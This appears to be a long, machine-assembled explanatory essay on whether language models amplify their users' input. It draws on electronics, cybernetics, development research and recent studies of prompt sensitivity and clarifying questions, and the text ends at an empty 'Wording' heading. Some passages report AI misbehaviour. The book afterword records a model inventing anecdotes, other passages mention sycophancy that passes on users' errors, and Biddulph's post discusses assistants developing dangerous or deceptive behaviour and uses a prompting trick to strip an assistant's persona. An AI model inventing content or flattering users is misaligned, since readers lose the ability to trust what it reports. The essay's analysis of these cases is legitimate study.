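# The language model as an amplifier of human input: the comparison and the evidence

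## Amplifiers, language models and the origin of the comparison

The amplifier comparison is the claim that a large language model, the kind of AI system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, enlarges whatever its user puts in, good or bad, and adds little of its own. On this view, a clear thinker gets stronger work out of the model, while a confused one gets longer, more fluent text that is still confused. Bloggers, executives and researchers all use the comparison. For example, *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) calls AI an amplifier of what software organisations already do well or badly. Two practical questions depend on whether the comparison is right: how far the quality of a request decides the quality of the answer, and whether people who rely on a model come to reason worse, either while they use it or once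 they no longer have it.

The word "amplifier" comes from electronics, where it has an exact meaning. Someone who uses it in that sense is claiming more than someone who uses it loosely.

### Gain, noise and distortion

An electronic amplifier takes a weak signal, such as the voltage from a microphone, and produces a stronger copy. To a first approximation:

output = gain × input + added noise + distortion

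Gain is the ratio of the output to the input. Noise is random variation unrelated to what the singer sang. Some arrives with the signal, and the amplifier's circuits add more. Distortion is a change the amplifier makes in the same direction every time.

If a signal of strength 10 arrives with noise of strength 1, its signal-to-noise ratio is 10. An amplifier with a gain of 10 raises the signal to 100 and the incoming noise to 10, and its own circuits add noise of strength 5. Because the two noises are independent, they sometimes reinforce and sometimes cancel each other, so their combined strength is √(10² + 5²) ≈ 11.2 rather than 15. The amplifier therefore makes the signal stronger but lowers the signal-to-noise ratio to 100 / 11.2, or about 8.9.

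More gain helps only a little. At a gain of 100, with the same 5 units of added noise, the incoming noise grows to 100, much more than the amplifier adds, so the ratio rises back to about 9.99 but can never exceed 10. A linear amplifier, one whose output is strictly proportional to its input, cannot improve the input's ratio because it multiplies signal and noise by the same number. To do better, a device has to treat signal and noise differently, which requires its designer to know something about the signal beforehand. For example, a filter that passes the frequencies of human speech and blocks the rest can clean up a recording of speech because its designer knew which frequencies speech occupies.

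Real amplifiers are linear only within limits. One that turns 2 volts into 20 and 3 volts into 30 would turn 50 volts into 500 if it stayed linear, but most reach their maximum output before that, so inputs of 50 and 60 volts produce the same output. Engineers call this clipping. Repetition is a simple way to distinguish it from noise. If an engineer plays the same note 25 times and averages the recordings, the noise falls to a fifth, because random errors shrink with the square root of the number of trials, but the peak remains clipped.

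For a language model, gain has to mean how much the answer improves as the user's input improves. This is a slope, so it can be small even when the answers are good. Suppose, with invented marks, that a careless request gets an answer worth 70 out of 100 and a careful request gets one worth 75. The gain is small because most of the 70 marks came from something other than the user's care. Input can be better by being more complete, more correct or more clearly worded, and it can easily have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a clearly worded question may rest on a false premise or leave out relevant facts.

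### Feedback

Feedback is output that returns as input. If an amplifier has gain g and a share β of its output goes back to the entrance, then the output y for an input x must satisfy y = g(x + βy). Solving for y gives an overall gain of

g / (1 − gβ)

With g = 2 and β = 0.4, the overall gain is 2 / 0.2 = 10, five times the gain of the amplifier alone. An input of 1 first produces an output of 2. Of that, 0.8 returns to the input and adds 1.6 to the output, of which 0.64 returns and adds 1.28. Each addition is four fifths of the one before, and the total output approaches 10. Small changes in β have large effects when gβ is close to 1. The overall gain is 20 at β = 0.45 and 100 at β = 0.49. When gβ reaches 1, the additions stop shrinking and the output grows until, in practice, clipping limits it. This is why a microphone howls when it is held too close to its own loudspeaker.

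Engineers more often subtract the returned share than add it. An amplifier with a raw gain of 1,000 that subtracts a tenth of its output from its input has an overall gain of about 9.9. If ageing parts halve the raw gain to 500, the overall gain falls only to about 9.8. Subtraction therefore removes most of the gain but makes what remains steadier. In a conversation with a language model, feedback occurs when the user builds the next message on the model's answer. A user who accepts each answer and pushes further in the same direction adds the output back. Checking the answer against an outside source and correcting it is closer to subtraction.

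### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large network of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by having the network predict the next word throughout an enormous body of text and correcting the numbers wherever the prediction is off. To use the finished model, a person enters a question or an instruction, called a prompt. The software usually attaches the earlier conversation and standing instructions from the company that runs the service. The network then assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could follow. The software draws one of them according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the text, and runs the network again for the next.

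Sampling is a language model's closest equivalent to amplifier noise. The same prompt can produce a different answer each time it is run, and averaging over many runs shows what is stable in the answers. There is also feedback within a single response. Each word the model generates becomes part of the input for the words after it, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

A network with only this training continues text, and may well follow a question with more questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations and then rewarding answers that human raters, other models or automatic tests score highly. The rewards leave lasting habits of tone, length and layout, and perhaps of opinion. These habits do not average out over repeated runs, and they count as distortion in the terms above.

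A ten-word question about the causes of the French Revolution brings back several paragraphs, and the dates and names in them come from the training text. This output does not look much like a louder copy of the prompt. Whether "amplifier" can still be the right word depends on the definition, and the writer who first applied the idea to intelligence defined it broadly enough to fit.

### Amplifying intelligence

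Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook on control and communication in machines and living things, defines an amplifier as a device that takes in a small amount of something and gives out a large amount of the same thing. A few amplifiers, such as a projector's lens, stretch the input itself, but most use the input to control the flow from a plentiful reservoir of whatever they emit. Ashby calls this second method supplementation, and his main example is a crane. The driver's effort on the control handle only moves switches, while coal or oil supplies the power to lift the load. Ashby holds that two views of the crane are both right. Its designer sees no real amplification, just as there is none when a boy "lifts" heavy weights by having his father lift them for him. The person who has to get ships loaded sees real amplification, because a small effort moves a large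 load.

The book then extends the idea of amplification from power to choice. The owner of some electrical apparatus faces hundreds of voltage fluctuations a second and cannot correct them by hand. But by choosing the mains stabiliser from a catalogue that also lists a television set and a frequency changer, the owner secures a year of corrections with one selection from three items. Similarly, keeping a water bath at the right temperature takes 100 corrections a day, or 36,500 yes-or-no decisions a year. If designing a thermostat takes the equivalent of 1,000 such decisions, the thermostat amplifies the designer's effort about 36-fold over the year. Ashby argues that solving a problem is largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of selecting the right item from a set of possibilities, so if selection can be amplified, intellectual power can be too. He imagines a "talking Black Box" that consistently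 gives correct answers to difficult problems, and thinks we could hardly deny that its behaviour amounted to high intelligence.

The weak step is equating intellectual power with selection, which Ashby offers only as "not impossible", in a chapter he describes as speculative. His examples matter more for the present comparison than his conclusion, because in all of them the reservoir supplies nearly everything. He concedes that the catalogue buyer's dependence on the manufacturer is "blatant". A better input also doesn't bring a proportionally better output. The buyer who picks the stabiliser gets a steady supply and the buyer who picks the television gets none, but choosing more carefully adds nothing once the choice is right. Ashby notes in passing that a radio amplifier has to keep the same ratio between input and output all along the scale, whereas for a crane the exact ratio hardly matters.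 A language model may be a good deal more like the crane, although people who say that it returns good thinking as better thinking and bad as worse are describing something like the radio amplifier.

Six years later the phrase appeared in computing. Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office, described how computers with screens might help people "approach a complex problem situation", understand it and solve it. In one passage, an architect sketches a building on a display while a computer "clerk" redraws the hillside, recalls the working lists and calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The project's staff first used the term "intelligence amplifier", which the report credits to Ashby, as a joke. They initially rejected it because they thought the only hope was to match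 existing human intelligence better to its problems. They later accepted it with the qualification that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of a trained person, language, methods and equipment, while the person's native intelligence stays the same.

That qualification separates how well the person and the machine perform together from how well the person performs alone, two things that casual talk of amplification conflates. Joint performance can improve while the person's own performance stays the same or gets worse. Engelbart, however, meant his tools to change the user, whereas an electronic amplifier leaves the microphone as it was. He proposed that the tools people use to handle symbols outside their heads affect both their language and their capacity for thought. The researchers tried the idea in reverse by tying a pencil to a brick and writing with it. Writing became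 slower, larger and more tiring, and Engelbart asked what would have become of record-keeping and long argument in a civilisation that had no better pen. The experiment shows that a worse tool slows writing, but the effect on thinking is conjecture.

### A magnifier of intent and capacity

The moral side of today's comparison, in which the tool makes good users better and bad ones worse, comes more from research on poverty. Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist, studied projects that brought computers to poor communities and was disappointed by them. In an essay for *Boston Review*, excerpted on a blog under the name of The Jester (2010), Toyama wrote that technology is "only a magnifier of human intent and capacity" and no substitute for either. Toyama (2011) developed this idea into a theory in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, and later called it the Law of Amplification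 in an interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

The theory's central claim is that technology multiplies people's capacities rather than adding to them. If one person has a capacity of 2 and another has 10, a technology that adds 5 to each leaves them at 7 and 15. They are still 8 apart, but the stronger now has about twice the capacity of the weaker instead of five times. A technology that doubles each capacity leaves them at 4 and 20, which widens the gap to 16. Someone with no capacity stays at zero however good the technology is. A common multiplier keeps the ratio at five to one, so for the stronger to pull ahead proportionally, as Toyama says they do, the multiplier has to be larger for them. The paper gives three reasons why it would be larger. Richer people have better access to technology, and its makers design it with them in mind. They bring more education, skill and useful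 contacts to it. And they are more likely to want to use it for study or work, while others, often after a day of hard labour, want entertainment.

The paper's main case is the telecentre, a kind of internet café that governments, charities and firms set up in poor villages to speed up their development. Supporters predicted distance education, telemedicine and doubled incomes. Most telecentres failed to cover running costs of over $100 a month, and many closed within months or years. In Toyama's reading of the research, the best single predictor of success was a capable, motivated person with a stake in the place. The paper also draws on earlier writers who had found the same pattern elsewhere. Philip Agre argued that the internet amplifies existing political forces, and Mark Warschauer found that computers helped well-run schools but did nothing for struggling ones, or harmed them.

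This is a substantial body of observation, though Toyama himself describes the telecentre research as limited in rigour and scale. The argument also relies on a thought experiment in which a university researcher and a poor farmer each get a day and an internet connection to raise money for charity, and the researcher obviously raises more. Some of the evidence in the paper counts against the argument. Public computers in American libraries bring a net benefit, particularly to people on low incomes, which Toyama attributes to higher levels of basic education and stronger institutions.

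The theory is harder to apply to language models. A telecentre computer could not read for an illiterate villager or write the business plan, so the villager still lacked the capacity to do those things. A language model can do a fair amount of both. If it supplies some of the capacity the user lacks, its effect is partly additive, and the differences between people could narrow. Toyama left room for such a case, ending with the question of whether "amplification" would itself need adjusting.

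### The comparison today

Current writing makes the comparison in a mild version and a strong one. The mild version compares the model to a preamplifier, the first stage in an audio chain, which raises the tiny voltage of a microphone or guitar pickup to a usable level. *The Gain Stage*, an undated blog post, is typical. It describes a user who types a half-formed intuition and gets back a structured argument, or complains that a design "feels wrong" and gets back three specific faults. The post claims that the information was already in the user's head: "You create the signal. The model just turns up the gain."

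A few paragraphs later the same post warns that muddled thinking comes back as "confident-sounding muddle" and a flawed premise as an eloquent case for it. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement. A preamplifier makes a faint signal louder but doesn't make a blurred one sharper, and if the three faults in the design are real and the user could not have named them, they most likely came from the model's training. The post offers a partial reply, that seeing a vague idea written out as definite claims exposes its gaps, so the user corrects it. That depends on feedback and on how carefully users read. It may be true of programmers who can run the code and watch it fail.

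Edo Segal, an executive at Napster, gives the strong version of the comparison in *The Sunrise*, the closing chapter of the 2026 book *You On AI*. He writes that AI amplifies whatever a person brings to it "with terrifying fidelity", biases and blind spots as much as strengths, and that it "does not filter" and "does not judge". *AI as Amplifier*, a companion page in the You On AI Field Guide, puts this as a rule of proportion, in which carelessness in the input becomes "carelessness at scale" in the output. Segal concludes that if the device never evaluates what it carries, the whole duty of evaluation falls on the user, who must become worthy of being amplified, above all by learning to ask better questions.

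The advice may be good whatever the model does, but the description of the device fits poorly with the book's own afterword, which Segal credits to the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, a collaborator on the text. The afterword says that revision caught vivid anecdotes the model had made up because a chapter's structure seemed to need them. It also says that the first draft contained nearly eight hundred em dashes, almost all of which were later removed. The model's account of why it wrote this way deserves little weight. Still, the author did not supply the invented anecdotes, and a punctuation habit that persists through a whole draft is distortion in the ordinary engineering sense.

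Orange Pill Wiki's *The Amplifier*, another companion page, partly credited to an AI model, defends the strong version against two objections. The first is that language models recombine material into something new, and the second is that their training favours some languages and cultures and reshapes what other users say. The page answers that amplifiers can also filter and transform, and that the quality of the output depends on the quality of the input "plus the characteristics of the amplifier". With that addition, no counterexample could refute the claim, because the input and the device together account for every possible result. The claim becomes informative again only when someone specifies how much of the output comes from each.

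## What the comparison predicts and where it fails in theory

Testing the amplifier comparison requires fixing its terms first. If the gain is above 1 and about the same for every user, and noise and distortion are small relative to the signal, four predictions follow: better input gives better output, differences between users widen, users' errors are enlarged, and the model adds little of its own.

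### The four predictions

Nearly any useful device gives better output when it gets better input, so the test is whether the output keeps improving as the input does. A researcher can ask a model the same question carelessly, then with increasing care, and compare the answers. If the model is an amplifier, each improvement in the question improves the answer. If answers stop improving once the question is clear enough, the model resembles Ashby's mains stabiliser, which does nothing extra for a buyer who chose it with special care.

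The prediction that differences widen is more demanding. If two users would score 40 and 80 out of 100 on a task without help, an amplifier with a gain of 1.2 lifts them to 48 and 96, and the gap between them grows from 40 points to 48. A levelling device whose output is 50 + 0.5 × input lifts them to 70 and 90, and the gap shrinks to 20. The better user still scores higher, because the slope of 0.5 is positive. Good prompts would therefore beat bad ones with either device, so researchers have to measure the gap to tell which one a language model resembles. The task must also be hard enough that users don't reach the maximum score. With a gain of 1.2, users who start at 85 and 95 both score 100, so the gap disappears even though the device is an amplifier.

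The weaker user in this example gains 8 points from the amplifier, but people who say that muddled thinking comes out worse mean that this user loses points. That requires a dividing line on the scale, with sound work above it and unsound work below. If the line is at 50 and the device multiplies the distance from it by 1.2, then 80 becomes 86 and 40 becomes 38. The gap is 48 again, but the weaker user would have done better alone. Popular versions of the comparison need this stronger claim, and a finding that weak users gain less than strong ones does not support it.

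A researcher can test whether a language model amplifies errors in its input by putting a false premise in a question. The answer may correct the premise, repeat it, or build several paragraphs of argument on it, and only the third counts as amplification.

The comparison predicts that the model adds little of its own. The clearest test is to give it almost no input, because at an input of zero an amplifier gives nothing, while the levelling device above still gives 50. Another test is to look for what the answers to many different users have in common, since facts, phrases and opinions that no user supplied must have come from the model. Taken literally, the prediction is already false, because the model supplied the names and dates in the answer about the French Revolution. A defender of the comparison has to restrict the prediction to something narrower, such as the user's purpose or the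 quality of the user's reasoning.

The predictions can fail separately. A model might add a lot and still widen differences between users, if skilled users get more out of what it adds.

### Why a text predictor might match its input

Next-word prediction gives a good theoretical reason to expect a language model to return work at the level of its input. Training rewards the model for continuing a text as its writer would have. Because the training text comes from many writers of very different ability, a good predictor has to estimate from the words so far what kind of writer produced them, and continue as that writer would. A confused question, for example, is more likely than a clear one to come from a page with confused answers.

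Suppose, with invented numbers, that expert continuations are right 90% of the time and novice ones 50%. If a prompt leads the network to assign a probability of 0.2 to an expert writer, its continuations are right 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58% of the time. If better wording raises that probability to 0.7, accuracy rises to 78%, even though the question is the same. By Bayes' rule, moving from 0.2 to 0.7 takes wording about nine times as likely to come from an expert as from a novice.

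This effect is weaker than amplification, though it looks similar. Suppose the two prompts came from a novice and an expert, who alone would be right 50% and 90% of the time. With the model they are right 58% and 78% of the time, so the gap between them has halved. Because the network cannot identify the writer with certainty, it mixes the two kinds of continuation and pulls both users towards the middle. If it could, each user would get back their own level. On these assumptions, inferring the writer can preserve the gap between users but never widen it.

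Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, set out this account and tested it on an invented encyclopedia. A third of the articles were by authors who believed one set of statements, a third by authors who believed another, and the rest by authors who believed both sets, including their contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote which. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token (a word or symbol) of an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type, 89% of the statements it generated fitted that type.

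Andreas also reports an experiment in which larger models of the time answered questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, the models answered about 38% of the questions truthfully. A prompt containing conspiracy theories lowered this to under 20%, and one that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised it to 58%, which still left 42% wrong. None of the prompts contained any information about the questions, so the difference came from the kind of writer they implied.

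Chess offers a cleaner test, because players have numerical ratings. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a language model on the written moves of 16 million human games. A classifier could distinguish weak players from strong ones using the model's internal states with about 90% accuracy, against 69% for an untrained network. The model won 69.6% of its games against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish, but only 16.7% when each game began with 20 random moves. One explanation is that random moves look like those of bad players, so the model predicts more bad moves. Karvonen tested this by taking the average difference between the model's internal states in strong and weak players' games and adding it to those states during play. The win rate after random openings rose to 43.2%, recovering about half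 the loss, so the model had been playing below its ability. The rest of the loss may have another cause, such as positions unlike any in the training games.

### How post-training can weaken the link

A chat assistant writes the next turn in a dialogue, as a different author from the user, rather than continuing the user's text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a network learns to simulate a wide range of characters during pretraining, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, the model's inference about who is writing is largely settled before the user types anything. In the earlier example, suppose post-training holds the chance that an expert is writing the answer at 0.95 after a careful prompt and 0.90 after a careless one. Accuracy is then 88% and 86%, so the advantage of better wording falls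 from 20 points to 2.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, show how little retraining this can take. They studied Maia-2, a chess network that predicts the move a human of a given rating would make, including mistakes. They used over a million positions in which the network blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one to test whether the low setting removes knowledge. It does not seem to, since classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal states with about 96% accuracy at every rating. They then retrained only the output layer, 8.2% of the network, to give the move the network already chose at its highest setting.

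In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. In the highest, it rose from 89.4% to 91.2%, so the gap between them shrank from 75 points to about 8. Nearly all the benefit went to the settings that had produced the worst moves. The effect was this large partly because the positions chosen were those where the rating mattered most. Jiao and colleagues also trained a separate output layer for each concept, and each layer worked much less well on the other concepts. Still, the result shows that a model can play badly because of how it uses its knowledge, and that training can change this without giving it new knowledge.

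Part of the link may survive post-training. Marks and colleagues cite work in which emotional conversations moved models away from the Assistant character, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. A model that no longer imitates an expert may also still adjust its writing when its reader is one. The main hypothesis of *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) is that a model will write more complex text if it takes its user for an expert, much as adults use shorter words with small children. Simpler text may help a novice if it leaves out only jargon, but may serve them worse if it also leaves out substance.

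### What an answer can and cannot carry

In information theory, the data-processing inequality sets a limit that holds for any model, however capable. If C depends on A only through B, then C cannot carry more information about A than B does. In symbols, I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026), an essay on generative models, explains the inequality as the impossibility of knowing "what has been forgotten before you heard about it".

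For a conversation, A is what the user wants, B is the prompt and C is the answer. Suppose a user wants a cover letter that is for a bank or a charity, formal or warm, and one page or half a page long. If all eight combinations are equally likely, it takes three bits, or three yes-or-no decisions, to pick one. A prompt for a formal letter to a bank supplies two bits. No model can work out the length from that prompt, so any model that picks one will be right half the time. If the letter names a previous employer who isn't in the prompt, the model has invented one.

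The limit applies only to this user's intent. The model also draws on knowledge of the world from its training text, so the letter can contain far more than the prompt did about how banks recruit and what such letters usually say. The claim that a model adds little of its own is therefore nearly true of what the user wants but badly wrong about everything else.

"Prompt" here has to include everything the model receives about the user, such as earlier messages, files and stored memories. The inequality also allows the model to repair many errors in the prompt. A misspelled word usually still shows which word the writer meant, and a model that knows the language can recover it, much as a speech filter cleans up a recording.

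Answers often fall short of the limit. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) examined messages in which someone shares something and wants either recognition or evaluation. In all six models studied, a simple classifier could tell from the internal states which of the two the sender wanted. Three of the six still failed by default to use this information in their answers, so a person who shared a finished project in the hope of recognition might get a critique of the code.

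The inequality has another gap that matters for the claim that a model merely brings out what was already in the user's head. Mutual information does not account for the work of extracting information. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that on the classical measures, mathematicians learn nothing by reasoning from axioms, and AlphaZero learned almost nothing on its way to superhuman chess, because it started from the rules alone. They propose a measure for observers with limited computing power, on which computation can create information. Their subject is training data, but the argument also applies to a user's ideas. If someone states five assumptions and the model finds that two of them conflict, the conflict follows from what the user wrote, but the user did not know about it. Describing the discovery as amplified input therefore understates what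 the model contributed.

### Why clarifying questions help

If the prompt lacks information the model needs, the model can guess it or ask for it. According to *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), the ideal output depends on both what the user stated and what the user left implicit, but the model starts with only what the user stated. In the cover letter example, the user's answer to one question about length supplies everything that was missing. The inequality still holds, but the input now includes that answer.

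M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, measured how much a model learns about a request by asking questions. They took very detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and gave the rest to a small language model as a request for an image. A second model played the user and answered questions from the full description. Without asking anything, the small model guessed 14.8% of the hidden details. With one question for each hidden detail, it recovered 27.7%, and after training that rewarded it for recovering details, 78.2%. The trained version did no better than the original when it could not ask, at 13.6%, so the gain came from better questions.

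They then ran a study with 76 people, who each looked at a photograph, described it, and answered questions for as long as they liked. Participants answered 2.8 questions per image on average with the trained assistant instead of 4.9, finished sooner, and got images somewhat closer to the original. The questions and answers were longer, so each exchange took more effort.

Whether a question is good depends on what the user cares about. M R and colleagues define a question's value as the expected quality of the best result after the user replies, minus that of the best result without the reply. By that measure, a question about the length of the letter has no value if the user does not care how long it is. *CLAIM* (2026) describes a different rule. Several models draft answers, and the method groups the drafts by meaning and selects the question whose likely reply would most reduce the spread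 between groups. This does not require knowing the user's priorities, but it can favour a question that settles a large but unimportant difference.

For a clarifying question to help, the user also has to know the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), on software tasks, contrasts "Can you provide more details?", which anyone can answer but which gives little guidance, with a question about the internal state of a cache manager, which most users cannot answer. The participants in the image study had the photograph in front of them throughout, whereas someone with a half-formed idea has nothing comparable to consult. Clarifying questions can therefore make up for an incomplete prompt much more easily than for a user who does not yet know what they want. They make the result depend less on how the user words the prompt, but it still depends a good deal on what the user knows.

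### An analogy from deep networks

A longer exchange can also be compared to a deep neural network. A signal in such a network passes through many layers, and each one multiplies its size by some factor. Over fifty layers, a factor of 1.1 at each layer makes the signal about 117 times larger (1.1⁵⁰), while a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to about 0.005 of its original size. Engineers call these exploding and vanishing signals. The corrections sent backwards through the layers during training grow or shrink in the same way, which made very deep networks hard to train until designers found ways to keep the factor close to 1.

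By analogy, a slight bias in each turn of a conversation might grow over fifty turns into a large error. The arithmetic does not establish this, because it assumes that the factor is the same each turn, that the effects of the turns multiply, and that the error is a quantity with known units. These assumptions may not hold for a conversation, and small departures from them can change the result completely. Suppose an error grows by a factor of 1.1 on four turns out of five, but on every fifth turn the user checks a source and halves it. After fifty turns it has shrunk to about 0.04 of its original size, instead of growing 117-fold. The analogy shows why the average factor matters so much, but we can only find that factor by observing real conversations.

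### A proposal to build amplifiers on purpose

In a LessWrong forum post in June 2025, *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants*, the AI safety researcher Caleb Biddulph proposed that developers should train models to be amplifiers. The post assumes that current models are not amplifiers. Biddulph's amplifier would receive the current state of a piece of work and evidence of what the user intends, then predict what the user would have produced with more time, energy or resources. If a user asked for an essay on the American Civil War, it would predict the essay that user would write after several hours of research.

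Much depends on the resources the model must simulate the user having, and Biddulph orders the possibilities from ordinary to strange, using fiction writing as the example. In the most ordinary case, the user works alone for a few hours and produces an amateur short story. In the next case, the user has a year. A training method, Iterated Distillation and Amplification, might approximate this. A model learns to imitate a person who has little time but can consult the model, and after many rounds it behaves like a large tree of short-lived copies of that person delegating to one another. In a further case, the user also has money. A thousand dollars might pay for a writing class and an editor, and a million for a team to make a film. In the strangest case, which Biddulph argues describes today's chatbots, an assistant does all the work without pay or any identifiable reason.

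The safety argument concerns how well each case defines correct behaviour. People do write stories in an afternoon, so a prediction of such a story can be right or wrong. Nobody can say what a perfectly helpful assistant would do in a new situation, because none has ever existed. Biddulph makes this point, as does nostalgebraist (2025) in *the void*. The gaps in the assistant's description leave room for dangerous behaviour to develop. Predicting the user leaves less room, because users do not scheme against themselves and a perfect autocomplete would go rogue only if the user was about to do so.

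Biddulph concedes several objections. A model that predicts only an afternoon's work can never exceed human performance. If it predicts the result of longer work, the prediction loses its meaning, and Biddulph asks what it would look like to spend a year on the perfect email to one's manager. Hired helpers have their own aims and may deceive, so a model that simulates them has to learn deception. Training by reward, which developers use heavily, pulls a model away from prediction altogether. Biddulph offers "a wild guess" that starting from a well-defined prediction would still make such training safer.

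The post also describes a trial in which Biddulph used a prompting trick meant to make Claude Opus 4 drop its assistant manner, gave it past writing and a rough outline, and had it predict the finished post. The draft sounded more like Biddulph than the usual assistant prose, but it needed significant edits. One commenter asked whether the trick had uncovered the underlying text predictor or the assistant was only imitating one, and suggested checking whether the model still gave a chatbot's narrow range of answers when asked for surnames or random numbers. The same doubt applies to any attempt to make a finished assistant work as an amplifier by prompting alone.

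Biddulph's device would also contradict one of the four predictions. Many people would notice their own mistakes if they had a few more hours, so an accurate forecast of their work would leave those mistakes out. It would keep the errors that no amount of the user's time would remove, including firm false beliefs and bad intentions.

### Rival images

Three other images compete with the amplifier, and each leads to different expectations about the same tests.

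| Image | Gap between users | A mistake in the prompt | What the model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Widens | Comes back larger | Little |
| Error corrector | Usually narrows | Disappears if the context gives it away | Knowledge of what people usually mean |
| Levelling device | Narrows | Matters less | A great deal, mostly to weak users |
| Assistant with dispositions of its own | Either | Depends on the disposition | Habits shared across users |

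An error corrector can make good input better and bad input worse without amplifying anything, which is the pattern the popular form of the amplifier comparison predicts. A simple way to protect a message is to send every symbol three times and let the receiver take the majority. If each copy is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, but if each copy is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. Something similar could happen when a model reads a long prompt. If most of the clues point to what the user meant, the model can correct the few that don't, but if most of them mislead, it may wrongly change the good ones to match.

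The comparison to a levelling device fits a model that knows more than most of its users and gives them all much the same help. It fits less well when users must judge the answer, because those who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one may lose the benefit. Experiments that measure who gains from assistance test this directly.

The image of an assistant with its own dispositions is the closest to the account Marks and colleagues give, and the hardest to turn into a formula. A habit of checking premises, for example, makes the model correct errors, while sycophancy makes it pass them on, and the same model can show both on different topics. Developers also change these dispositions between versions. If this image is right, language models do not have a fixed gain as a particular amplifier does, and researchers have to measure gain again for each model and kind of task.

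## Tests of the model alone: how the prompt changes the answer

Researchers can measure gain without users by sending a model several versions of one request and scoring the answers. Models respond differently to bad wording, missing information and factual errors. Random variation from sampling complicates every comparison.

### How much answers vary by chance

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each word of an answer. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable word, so identical prompts should get identical answers, but often they don't. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of removing patients' details from hospital notes, gives three causes. Graphics processors round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. Cloud services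 send identical requests to different hardware. A single changed word fragment early in a long answer can change all the text after it.

The resulting variation may be only a few points. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) ran the same test three times to see how well models support clinical claims with verbatim quotes. On its summary measure, GPT-5.4 scored 75.6, 81.3 and 78.5, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 36.4, 40.6 and 40.6. The variation can be much larger in programming contests. *When Elo Lies* (2026) converted models' results on identical contest problems into Elo ratings, the system chess players use. MiniMax-M2 was rated 1832, 1503 and 1483 in three runs because it solved different problems each time. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 349 points above another, the gap between the first and third runs, is expected to take about 88% of the points in their games.

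Averages over many questions hide most of this variation. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) divided the variation in reasoning scores among its possible causes and found that differences between whole runs explained only about 1%, while roughly a quarter had no identified cause. A model's change from a right answer in one run to a wrong one in the next would fall into that unexplained quarter, because such changes largely cancel out over a whole run. Someone comparing average scores can therefore mostly ignore them, but they can determine whether a user with a single question gets the right answer.

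### Separating wording from chance

A researcher has to repeat each wording several times to separate the effect of wording from chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the reasonable wordings of a question get a right answer 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. If the researcher sends the same wording twice, the two answers disagree (one right, one wrong) 18% of the time for the better wordings and 50% for the worse ones. The average is 34%, all of it due to chance. If the researcher instead picks a wording at random for each answer, the two disagree 42% of the time. The extra 8 points come from wording, which accounts for 8/42, or about 19%, of the variation. With only one answer per wording, the researcher would see the 42% but could not tell how much of it was due to chance.

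*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used this design to put about 400 questions, each in seven equivalent wordings, to four models, with five answers collected for every wording. The questions came from three tests, giving 12 combinations of model and test. In 11 of them, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For example, on questions that invite common misconceptions, answers from the small model Qwen-3 8B differed 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% when it changed. By the arithmetic above, wording accounts for about 62% of that variation. In the exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, which left little to vary.

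Asking a question five times in different wordings, rather than five times in the same wording, raised the chance of at least one right answer by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the chance that all five were right by 0.5 to 11.3 points. A user who can recognise a right answer is therefore better off rephrasing the question before trying again. Repeated runs of a single wording also overstate how reliably the model answers correctly, which matters to a user who can't recognise a right answer.

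Faghih and colleagues also tested more than twenty models, most of them small, on a larger set of questions. The median model answered 55% of the misconception questions correctly in some wordings but not in others. The figure was 37% for exam questions from many subjects, and between 20% and 24% for questions in mathematics and the use of software tools. A little of this variation is chance, since they ran each wording only once and some chance remains even at temperature zero. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) takes a similar approach, using ten repeats of one wording to measure chance and 30 wordings at temperature zero to measure the effect of wording. Both methods therefore slightly overstate the effect of wording.

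Users can't know which of several equivalent wordings will work, so the effect of wording looks like noise to them. Unlike sampling noise, it doesn't average out when they repeat the same prompt. Its size relative to sampling noise depends on what the researcher scores. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the prompt explained 36% of the variation in originality and resampling explained 11%. For fluency (the number of ideas), the prompt explained 4% and resampling 34%.

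### Wording

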